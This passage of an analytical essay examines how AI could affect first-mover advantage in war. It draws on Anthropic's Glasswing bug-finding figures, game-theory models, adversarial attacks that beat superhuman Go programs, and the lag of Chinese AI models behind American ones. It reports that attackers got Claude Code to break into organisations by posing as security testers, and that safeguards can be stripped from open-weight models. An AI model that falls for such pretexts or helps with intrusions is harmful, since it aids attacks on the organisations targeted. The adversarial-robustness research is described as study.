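In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, an experiment that bears directly on the first-mover argument. It withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and offered up to $100 million of free use to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic expected models with the same abilities to be widespread soon, and wanted defenders to fix what they could before then. The experiment had no comparison group, and Anthropic sells the model whose results it reports.

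The model found flaws that extensive searching had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Lohn and Jackson assume that simple automated testing eventually runs out of flaws to find. These cases suggest that a different search method can then find more.

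After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Later totals are much larger. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. By October, Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500, and reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the organisations had released over 9,300 patches, and that the data came from only 33 organisations.

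That is about one patch for every fourteen flaws. This ratio probably makes the defenders' position look worse than it is, since one patch can fix several flaws and many minor flaws may never need one. If every patch had fixed exactly one serious flaw, more than two-thirds of the serious flaws would have remained open.

The figures for open-source software are more detailed because Anthropic publishes a running count. Maintainers had patched only 75 serious flaws by late May. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted flaws of every severity as follows.

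| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review, so the reports didn't all go through the same stages. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of what they had received. About 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer. The firms had confirmed several thousand more candidates than Anthropic had reported after review.

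The gap between candidates and patched flaws has been widening. Between early September and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by about 11,800 while the number of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629, so the models added about 57 candidates for each new patch. In May, Anthropic could fairly explain the low number of patches by saying that most maintainers were still within their 90 days. By November, some of the serious reports had been with maintainers for longer than that.

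### How real is the backlog?

Many of the candidate flaws may not matter. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws and attacks and has followed the project since it began.

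Anthropic offered software maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings directly. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the scanner's reports. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Curl is only one project, and a strict one, but its maintainers confirmed a far smaller share than the 94 per cent that outside firms confirmed as real. The firms check whether a bug exists, while maintainers also check whether an attacker could use it.

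VulnCheck counts even fewer repairs than Anthropic does, with 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding, against 629 in the summary count. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September and could not explain it. The ledger also marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates of flaws that others had already reported, up from two in September. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may only reflect when entries were recorded. Duplicates shrink the backlog, but they also mean that flaws do not stay private while they wait, since other people's models are finding them too.

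Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, objects more broadly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its numbers, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, the partners' head start was smaller than Anthropic claimed, because attackers with ordinary models could have been finding the same flaws. That would make the slow repairs more worrying.

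The strongest evidence that the danger is overstated is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But many of those 442 already have patches, and the count is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws still unpatched, which a well-equipped attacker would most like to find. Attacks on unpublished flaws are also harder to notice.

### Which step was slow?

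The window model predicts that fielding takes longest, but in Glasswing the delay built up earlier, while people checked whether findings were real and repairs were safe. Anthropic calls human review of its findings the rate-limiting step, and six firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates by November. Maintainers then had to repeat some of that work.

Writing a patch seems to take less time than getting it accepted. On average, maintainers took two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. That average presumably leaves out flaws they hadn't yet patched, so the true figure is longer. An agent told about a flaw can often draft a repair, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can. But maintainers have reason not to simply accept such drafts, since in the matches between agents, more than half of the teams that made a repair had also lost some of their services.

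Who owns the code makes a large difference to how quickly flaws get patched. Anthropic also sells a scanning tool to companies, which used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers patched 629 in roughly seven months, or about 20 a week, even though those flaws were found with Mythos, a stronger model at this work. The comparison is rough, because the flaws may have differed in difficulty and nobody has published how many companies were involved. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

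Glasswing doesn't measure how quickly owners install the patches, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the repair. The company warns that this doesn't mean many users have installed it. For installation times, the older figures from Lohn and Jackson, which show long delays, are still the better guide. There are some signs of faster releases, such as a Palo Alto Networks update with more than five times the usual number of patches, but a larger update also gives users more to test before they can install it.

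Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give defenders 30 days instead of 90 between reporting a serious flaw and publishing it. After a patch is released, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 to publish the full technical details. Its reasons are that AI now helps to write patches and that others increasingly find the same flaws independently.

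A deadline can hurry a maintainer who has been putting off a repair, but it can't help one who has too many reports. Anthropic says it will agree on a workable rate with maintainers before it sends large batches. For open-source software, delaying the explanation of a flaw may matter less than it appears, because the repaired code is public from the day of release. The delay protects users only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from that code.

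### From software to physical forces

A patch can reach a connected machine in minutes, but by November open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them, even though defenders had been given a powerful model first. Countermeasures that must be manufactured will usually take longer, as Ukraine's interceptors did. But much of the delay in open-source software comes from volunteers who have other jobs and no obligation to fix flaws. An army can order its soldiers to adopt a countermeasure, as British headquarters did with the wet cloths at Ypres. Headquarters didn't wait to see how well the cloths worked, because the men had nothing better. A bank would not install an untested patch that might stop payments.

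Some military countermeasures are themselves software, such as a new list of radio frequencies, a jammer's settings or a model that recognises a new kind of drone. Software security is the best guide to these, and Delta's developers already send out updates in days. Much other military software runs inside ships, aircraft and missiles that engineers must test again after any change. Anthropic will similarly negotiate extensions to its new deadlines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that only a change to a shared technical standard can fix. Allied forces that use a common radio standard would have the second problem, because no member could fix a flaw in it alone.

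AI is probably better at designing countermeasures in software than in war. A defender can search the whole program, test a repair by running the attack again, and easily repeat this thousands of times. An army has no complete description of the enemy's methods and cannot replay a battle. A correct patch also permanently removes the flaw from every machine that installs it, whereas the Russians responded to Ukraine's interceptors by building faster drones. I would therefore treat the 90 per cent repair rate in *BountyBench* as an upper limit on what the same models could have done for an army facing a new tactic.

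Armies have one advantage over software companies in that they don't have to publish their countermeasures. A company must give its patch to every customer at about the same time, and some of those customers are attackers. An army can hold back a countermeasure until enough units have it and then use it everywhere at once, although units at the front go without that protection in the meantime. The secrecy ends when the enemy captures updated equipment. If the change is in software, the enemy can then use AI to read it, much as attackers read a patch, and start work on a way around it before the army finishes updating its equipment.

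## Does every new use have a counter that AI can find?

AI can speed up the search for a counter only if a counter exists. One always exists in rock, paper, scissors, because every move loses to another. Game theorists call such a contest cyclic, or non-transitive. In a transitive contest, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so competitors can be ranked by strength and the weaker one loses whatever it tries. A rival facing a new use can counter it with a new idea if the contest is cyclic, but if the contest is transitive it needs more strength, such as more aircraft, shells or trained crews, which usually take longer to get than an idea.

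### Most games are partly cyclic

Many real games combine the two, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They picture all the ways of playing a game as an upright spinning top. A strategy's height shows its strength, and the top's width at that height shows how many cycles there are among strategies of about that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where bad play loses to almost everything, and narrow again near the stem, where few ways of playing well remain. It is wide in between, where many styles beat one another in circles. The researchers proved that a broad class of games has this shape and tested it on nine two-player games.

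*JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, found the same shape in more than 10,000 games that people played online. Cycles were most common in the middle of the study's strength scale, between 0.4 and 0.6.

If war is similar, a fast search for counters helps most when the two forces are about equally strong. Russia and Ukraine fit that description and have found many answers to each other's drones and jamming. A much weaker force would gain less from the same search, because most of the strategies that could beat its opponent need strength it doesn't have. Go and xiangqi players start with equal resources and differ only in skill. Because armies start with unequal forces, the stronger side probably beats the weaker one more consistently in war than in any board game, though nobody has mapped war in this way.

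### What one stronger move is worth

*Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) examines how much a player gains from a new, more versatile move. Dynamite beats Rock and Paper but loses to Scissors. If both players have it, neither has a reason to play Paper, because Dynamite does at least as well against every move. The game becomes Rock, Scissors, Dynamite, with the same cycle as before, and neither player is better off.

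If only one player has Dynamite, the game looks like this. The numbers are that player's results, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

| Holder plays | Rival plays Scissors | Rival plays Rock | Rival plays Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dynamite | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The holder does best by playing Rock four times in nine, Dynamite three times and Scissors twice, in random order. Against Scissors, it wins 4/9 of games with Rock and loses 3/9 with Dynamite, a net gain of 1/9. Its net gain against Rock and Paper is also 1/9. So whatever the rival does, the holder wins on average one more game in every nine than it loses. Counting draws as half a win, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55.6 per cent, which is less than most people would expect from a move that beats two of the rival's three.

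The holder also plays Dynamite only a third of the time, as often as it used to play Paper. Its extra wins come from Rock, because the rival has to play Scissors more often to guard against Dynamite, and Rock beats Scissors. Lohn compares this to a basketball player whom opponents guard so closely that teammates are free to score. A military use can work the same way. Drones in Ukraine have forced both armies to advance on foot in small groups, which slows them even on days when no drone attacks.

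Lohn then extends the game. In one version each ordinary move beats one opposing move, loses to one and draws with the rest. If there are seven such moves, and Dynamite beats three of them, draws with three and loses to one, its holder gains only one extra win in 35 games. The value depends mainly on how many opposing moves Dynamite fails to beat. By Lohn's own formula, a Dynamite that beats three of four opposing moves is worth one extra win in eight games, slightly more than in the original game, so his summary that the value falls once the game has more than three moves is not quite right. But in games of this type the holder cannot gain more than that as long as the rival has a move that beats Dynamite, however many other moves Dynamite defeats.

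Without that single counter, Dynamite beats everything. If only one side has it, that side wins every game, and if both have it, every game is a draw. Of the historical cases, the atomic bomb comes closest to this, because the Soviet Union could copy it but not counter it.

Lohn doubts that anyone can keep AI from rivals completely, so he also gives the rival a weaker Dynamite. In the seven-move game, the stronger player's Dynamite beats three moves and the rival's beats two. If the rival's beats two badly chosen moves, the stronger player still gains, but only one game in 45 instead of one in 35. If it beats a better pair, the stronger player does worse than its rival by one game in 56. The stronger player cannot easily replace the moves in that pair, and one of them is its only protection against the move that beats its own Dynamite. A rival with a less capable AI could therefore keep up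 by finding a few important counters. Lohn built this example to show that such a reversal can happen, and doesn't claim that it usually does.

The model assumes that both players know every move and its results, that all wins count equally, and that moves cost nothing. Above all, it assumes that the rival has the counter ready from the first game. Suppose the rival doesn't know about Dynamite and keeps playing Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. The player with Dynamite can then use it every time, winning two games in three and losing one. That net gain of one game in three is three times what Dynamite is worth once the rival has adjusted. Most of a new move's value in this small game therefore depends on surprise, and a war may give the rival only a few games in which to adjust.

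### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs far surpassed the best human players years ago. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a simple trick that would defeat one by training an attacker only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but could not see its parameters. It won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

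The attacker lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring in time. The trick could beat KataGo even when the program examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A human novice can learn to counter this trick from a short explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to teach the program the counter by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that showed the trick. Later versions hardly ever fell for the original attack, but by May 2023 a retrained attacking program was winning 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo.

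Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's method. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and the third was a strong Go program they built on a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often the new attackers won. A defender that searches more positions per move is harder to beat.

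| Defence | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| More example positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The attack on the December 2023 version was of a new kind. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating a board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. All the other attacks in the table were variants of the ring. Human players see little difference between the variants and can handle all of them, but the programs treated each one almost as a new problem.

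The attackers kept the edge in these experiments. The new attacker in the fourth row took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defender, though the comparison is a little unfair because the defender's total evidently includes the ordinary training that made it good at Go. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but they could not produce a defence against attacks that the program had not yet encountered.

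The defences still made some difference. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions won only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096, and more training did not help. The original attacker had won 97 per cent against an undefended KataGo that searched 4,096 positions.

Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training the programs by having them play against themselves. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never see the strange positions that would expose its mistakes. Czarnecki and colleagues had given a similar reason for training against a varied population of strategies. An army that tests its tactics only against a simulation of its own thinking could miss its own mistakes in the same way.

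Militaries use AI to recognise targets and combine sensor data, and these systems could also have blind spots that an enemy's AI would find. Researchers have paid little attention to how attacks on military AI might affect stability between states, according to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry. An enemy would find such attacks harder to develop than the Go researchers did, because it could not test them thousands of times against a frozen copy of the other side's system. It would come much closer to having such a copy if it captured a drone with the software intact, or if the system relied on an open-weight model.

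### Programs that evolve against each other

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write warriors, the small programs that compete in the 1984 programming game Core War. Warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others while it keeps running. Some scatter faulty instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the enemy before they attack. These methods can beat one another in cycles.

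The researchers first tried to counter 294 human-written warriors. Warriors that the language model wrote without a search beat 1.7 per cent of them on average. The researchers then ran a separate search against each human warrior. The model proposed a thousand changes, the simulator tested the results, and the search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. Together, the resulting warriors beat or drew with 96.3 per cent of the human ones, but a single warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average.

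Nearly every human warrior therefore had a counter that a machine could find, but most of the counters worked against only a few opponents. A defender with a library of such counters must still recognise which opponent it faces to choose the right counter, so designing counters quickly does not remove the need for detection.

In the main experiment, each round of the search produced a new warrior that had to fight all the earlier winners at once. The researchers ran this from 96 starting points and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. The winners became better all-rounders over the rounds, and one warrior beat 80 per cent of human-written opponents. The runs also slowly converged on similar behaviour, although the warriors' code stayed different.

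The researchers also found 77 per cent fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when each new warrior had to fight ten earlier winners rather than one. In any such cycle, the newest warrior loses to an older one. Armies run a similar risk if they drop a defence once the enemy has stopped using the attack it counters, because the enemy could then bring that attack back.

The design gave each new warrior an advantage, because it could adapt to earlier winners that never changed. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find counters, but not how a contest would go if both sides adapted at the same time. In this game, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, was enough to find counters when paired with an exact simulator. Larger models did not do significantly better in early trials.

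As in software security, the search could test every idea by running it, but an army cannot run a battle to test an idea. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) notes that AI delivers its best results when a machine can check the answer. An army can check whether a new radio setting defeats a captured jammer, but only roughly whether a new method of attack will make an enemy brigade retreat. AI should therefore find counters to equipment sooner than counters to plans.

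### RAND's four competitions

Games leave out numbers, cost and the fog of war. Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, considered all three in a January 2026 report on how AI could change four basic contests in war. They assumed that both sides have advanced AI and adapt to each other. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* reprints their main findings, and ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes some of their reasoning.

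RAND's researchers expect AI to shift the balance between quality and quantity towards quantity, because it could make cheap uncrewed aircraft and weapons much more capable. They illustrate this with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number. The German Me 262 jet of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, and the researchers treat that as roughly the largest quality advantage one can expect against a capable opponent.

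Suppose 300 excellent jets with this ninefold advantage meet 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win and about 300 of them survive. Quantity used to be the more expensive choice because it needed three times as many aircraft and pilots. But RAND's researchers estimate that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, so three times as many would cost about two-thirds as much. That estimate is untested because nobody has yet bought robotic fighters in such numbers, and experience suggests that air forces tend to add expensive features.

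The researchers expect AI to improve both hiding and finding. It will quickly combine data from many sensors, but militaries can also use it to run elaborate deceptions, so they do not expect it to simply favor finding. They expect leaders will still do best to set goals and let local units decide how to reach them, because forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. They therefore do not expect command to shift to one central AI or to fully independent swarms.

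In cyber conflict they expect AI to favour defence in the long term, mostly by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. Attackers will keep some ability to break in, and an AI system that guards a network becomes a target itself. The benefit to defence may also take time to arrive, since open-source maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic's models found.

The overall advice, which MIT Security Studies Program's *Burdette* (2026) quotes, is that the US military should use AI in ways that draw on "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The researchers warn against hoping for an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI, partly because they assume the opponent also has advanced AI. The warning applies less to a period in which only one side has it.

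### How deception could slow a counter

A rival cannot counter a use that it has misunderstood. RAND's researchers describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deceptions. It could direct decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic and choose which real units the enemy should see. *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019) had already proposed the idea under the same name.

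Such a machine would make detection take longer, because the rival would see many apparent changes and have to work out which one caused its losses. It could also make a counter take longer to design. A model needs examples of real signals to learn to tell them from fakes, and War on the Rocks predicts that militaries will spoil these examples by adding false signs of forgery to their own genuine radio traffic. The rival's AI would then learn the wrong distinction, however fast it was trained. A counter built on that mistake might fail in the field, forcing the rival to start again.

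According to ScienceBlog, RAND's researchers argue that better computers cannot fully solve this problem because combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. But an army rarely needs an exact answer, and quick approximations work well on many problems of this kind. The report's more important point is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

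Decoys take money and crews, and false radio traffic may confuse friendly units. Deception also works best for hiding plans and movements. An army can conceal which units will attack and when, but concealing why a shell missed is much harder once the enemy has recovered the shell.

### Which uses will rivals counter quickly?

Counters should come fastest to uses that depend on one setting or habit of the enemy, such as a radio frequency, a flight altitude, a supply route or a flaw in a program. These counters often need no new equipment, and a machine can test them. The attacker can also change the setting again, so the two sides may keep countering each other for a long time. Excalibur shells and Russian drones that climbed above the guns are examples.

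Tricks against AI systems may last longer than their simplicity suggests. The Go results imply that a defender can quickly train away each version of a trick, but that the enemy can then find another version that exploits the same weakness. If we measured only the time to each repair, the defender would seem to be keeping up even as it kept losing games to the same idea. People who understand the weakness can sometimes stop the trick entirely, as amateur Go players do, so an army would benefit from having people check for what its AI misses.

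Some uses have a known counter, but somebody must make it in large numbers. AI can shorten the design work but helps less with production, and production is what delayed Ukraine's interceptors against jet drones.

Uses that rest on sheer numbers are the hardest to counter with an idea, though an idea can still help. In RAND's example, the 950 drones win only because they all fight at once. If the jets could catch them in two groups of 475 and fight one group at a time, then by the same law the jets would destroy both and have about 200 aircraft left. An AI that found a way to split the swarm would have found a real counter. But for the price of 300 J-20s, the side with the drones could have about 1,400 of them, enough to win even if the jets split the swarm in half. The jets would then have to divide it into three equal groups and beat them in turn, which is harder to arrange, and buying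 still more drones would raise the number of groups needed.

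## How far behind are rivals' AI models, and how do they catch up?

In most of the experiments described so far, both sides had AI of about the same quality. In a real contest, the leader would probably have better models than its rival. American companies build the most capable models and mostly keep the weights private, while nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight. Most estimates from 2026 put the Chinese models four to ten months behind.

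### The measured gaps

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, on average, between January and late May 2026. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a gap of three months, which is probably where Dotterrer got his figure. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. That gap has ranged from four months to fourteen, the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4.

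The most careful estimate for cyber attacks comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, though it treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

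CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found a larger gap. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed | 3 |
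| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed, cyber tasks only | 4–7 |

The gap may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could reach nine months as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips and copy American models.

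### From a score to a number of months

Researchers measure a lag by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best one. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, when the previous best models scored about 150. If any higher score counts as a lead, Kimi was 153 days behind, or about five months. But the scores are uncertain by several points, so one might ignore a lead of less than two points. The American lead then dates from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, and the lag falls to a little over four months.

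Epoch AI's main estimate, an average lag of four months, uses a lenient rule of this kind. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from resampled test results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. A rough check supports the longer lag: the average gap was 8 points, and Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

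A small gap in scores can correspond to a substantial gap in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which describes the American lead as "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The measured gap also depends on the test. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against GPT-5.5's 96 on a set of hard science questions, but 32 per cent against 71 on difficult hacking puzzles. A test no longer separates good models once most of them can answer nearly all of its questions.

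CAISI combines its tests by assigning each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The chance of success depends on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about 25% of the time.

### Why the real gap may differ

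*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Open-weight models took four to six months to catch up on public benchmarks, where developers can train on the questions or on very similar tasks, and eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions developers cannot see. Even private benchmarks resemble the exercises that developers train on, so the gap on real work could be larger still. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) similarly interprets the UK cyber results as showing that open-weight models can look strong but apply their skills less well to new problems.

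Estimates of the lag also exclude models that the leader has but has not released. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026, about six weeks before any outside organisation.

Other errors make the gap look too large. To keep their questions private, evaluators often run Chinese models on servers not run by the developer, and those servers sometimes run the models badly. UK AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tasks, though a determined attacker would. A Chinese ministry could presumably also get a model from a Chinese company before its release. On balance, six to eight months seems a fairer estimate of the gap in general ability than the three or four that people often quote.

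All these figures measure past gaps. A leader planning a campaign needs to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, which can be longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, estimated that Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The analyst also extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies and expected them to match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 8.8 months after its release. The forecast assumes that these trends hold, and its uncertainty range runs from under seven months to over twelve.

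### How rivals catch up

Rivals can use published research to catch up, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. DeepSeek recombined techniques from Western research papers and released R1 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. R1 matched o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks. A rival that catches up this way also learns how to build the next model. DeepSeek published its own method, and other Chinese companies built on it within months.

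When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the finished model, and the developer cannot take it back. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military assistant called ChatBIT. They claimed that it beat models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not practically enforce it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the PLA no longer needs American ones, and other countries can download the Chinese models too.

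Distillation lets a rival learn from a model that it can only query. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3. A joint congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

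Nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation contributes. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on one popular index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power behind them. Distillation would explain that, but so would training models to score well on the index, or the fact that catching up is easier than leading.

Distillation probably passes on some abilities better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of the target, while the best American models gained it for 20 flaws on average. A copier can train only on what the stronger model will answer, and the public versions of American models have safeguards that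 block much of this work. That would explain the result, although Moonshot's smaller computing budget could too.

A rival that stole the leader's model weights would have no lag on the day of the theft. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and it would fall behind again as the leader improved its own. The best-known leak of weights, that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, was not a theft by a foreign state, but it let outside developers adapt a model that Meta had given only to approved researchers.

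A rival can rent the leader's current public model for the price of a subscription, without copying anything. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The AI did most of the work, after the attackers told it that they were security professionals testing defences. A provider can, however, watch what its customers ask and cut them off, as Anthropic did, so a government would be unwise to count on rented access in a war with the provider's country.

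### What keeps the gap open

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese companies are good at doing more with fewer chips, and they have also used American chips, some rented in other Asian countries.

Export controls are the main American tool for limiting China's computing power, and the policy has changed repeatedly. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022. In January 2025 it added worldwide quotas, but announced within four months that it would drop them. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters mainly used chips of that generation. This autumn it tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Tom's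 Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases as a result, which suggests that the controls work when the government enforces them.

Keeping methods secret slows copying less than companies would like. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in under five months without a full account of how OpenAI had built it. Companies now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning because it is valuable for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

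Companies can also release a model in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Customers therefore cannot easily rent or distil those features. Anthropic had gone further with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders. A rival can still develop the same ability itself, so staged release gives defenders time to prepare but not lasting protection. UK AISI notes that developers have no such control over open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

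### Do freely moving ideas make fielding speed decisive?

In a March 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Dotterrer argues that when ideas spread this quickly, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use fastest. That takes computers to run the models, people to adapt them and an organisation that can deploy them quickly.

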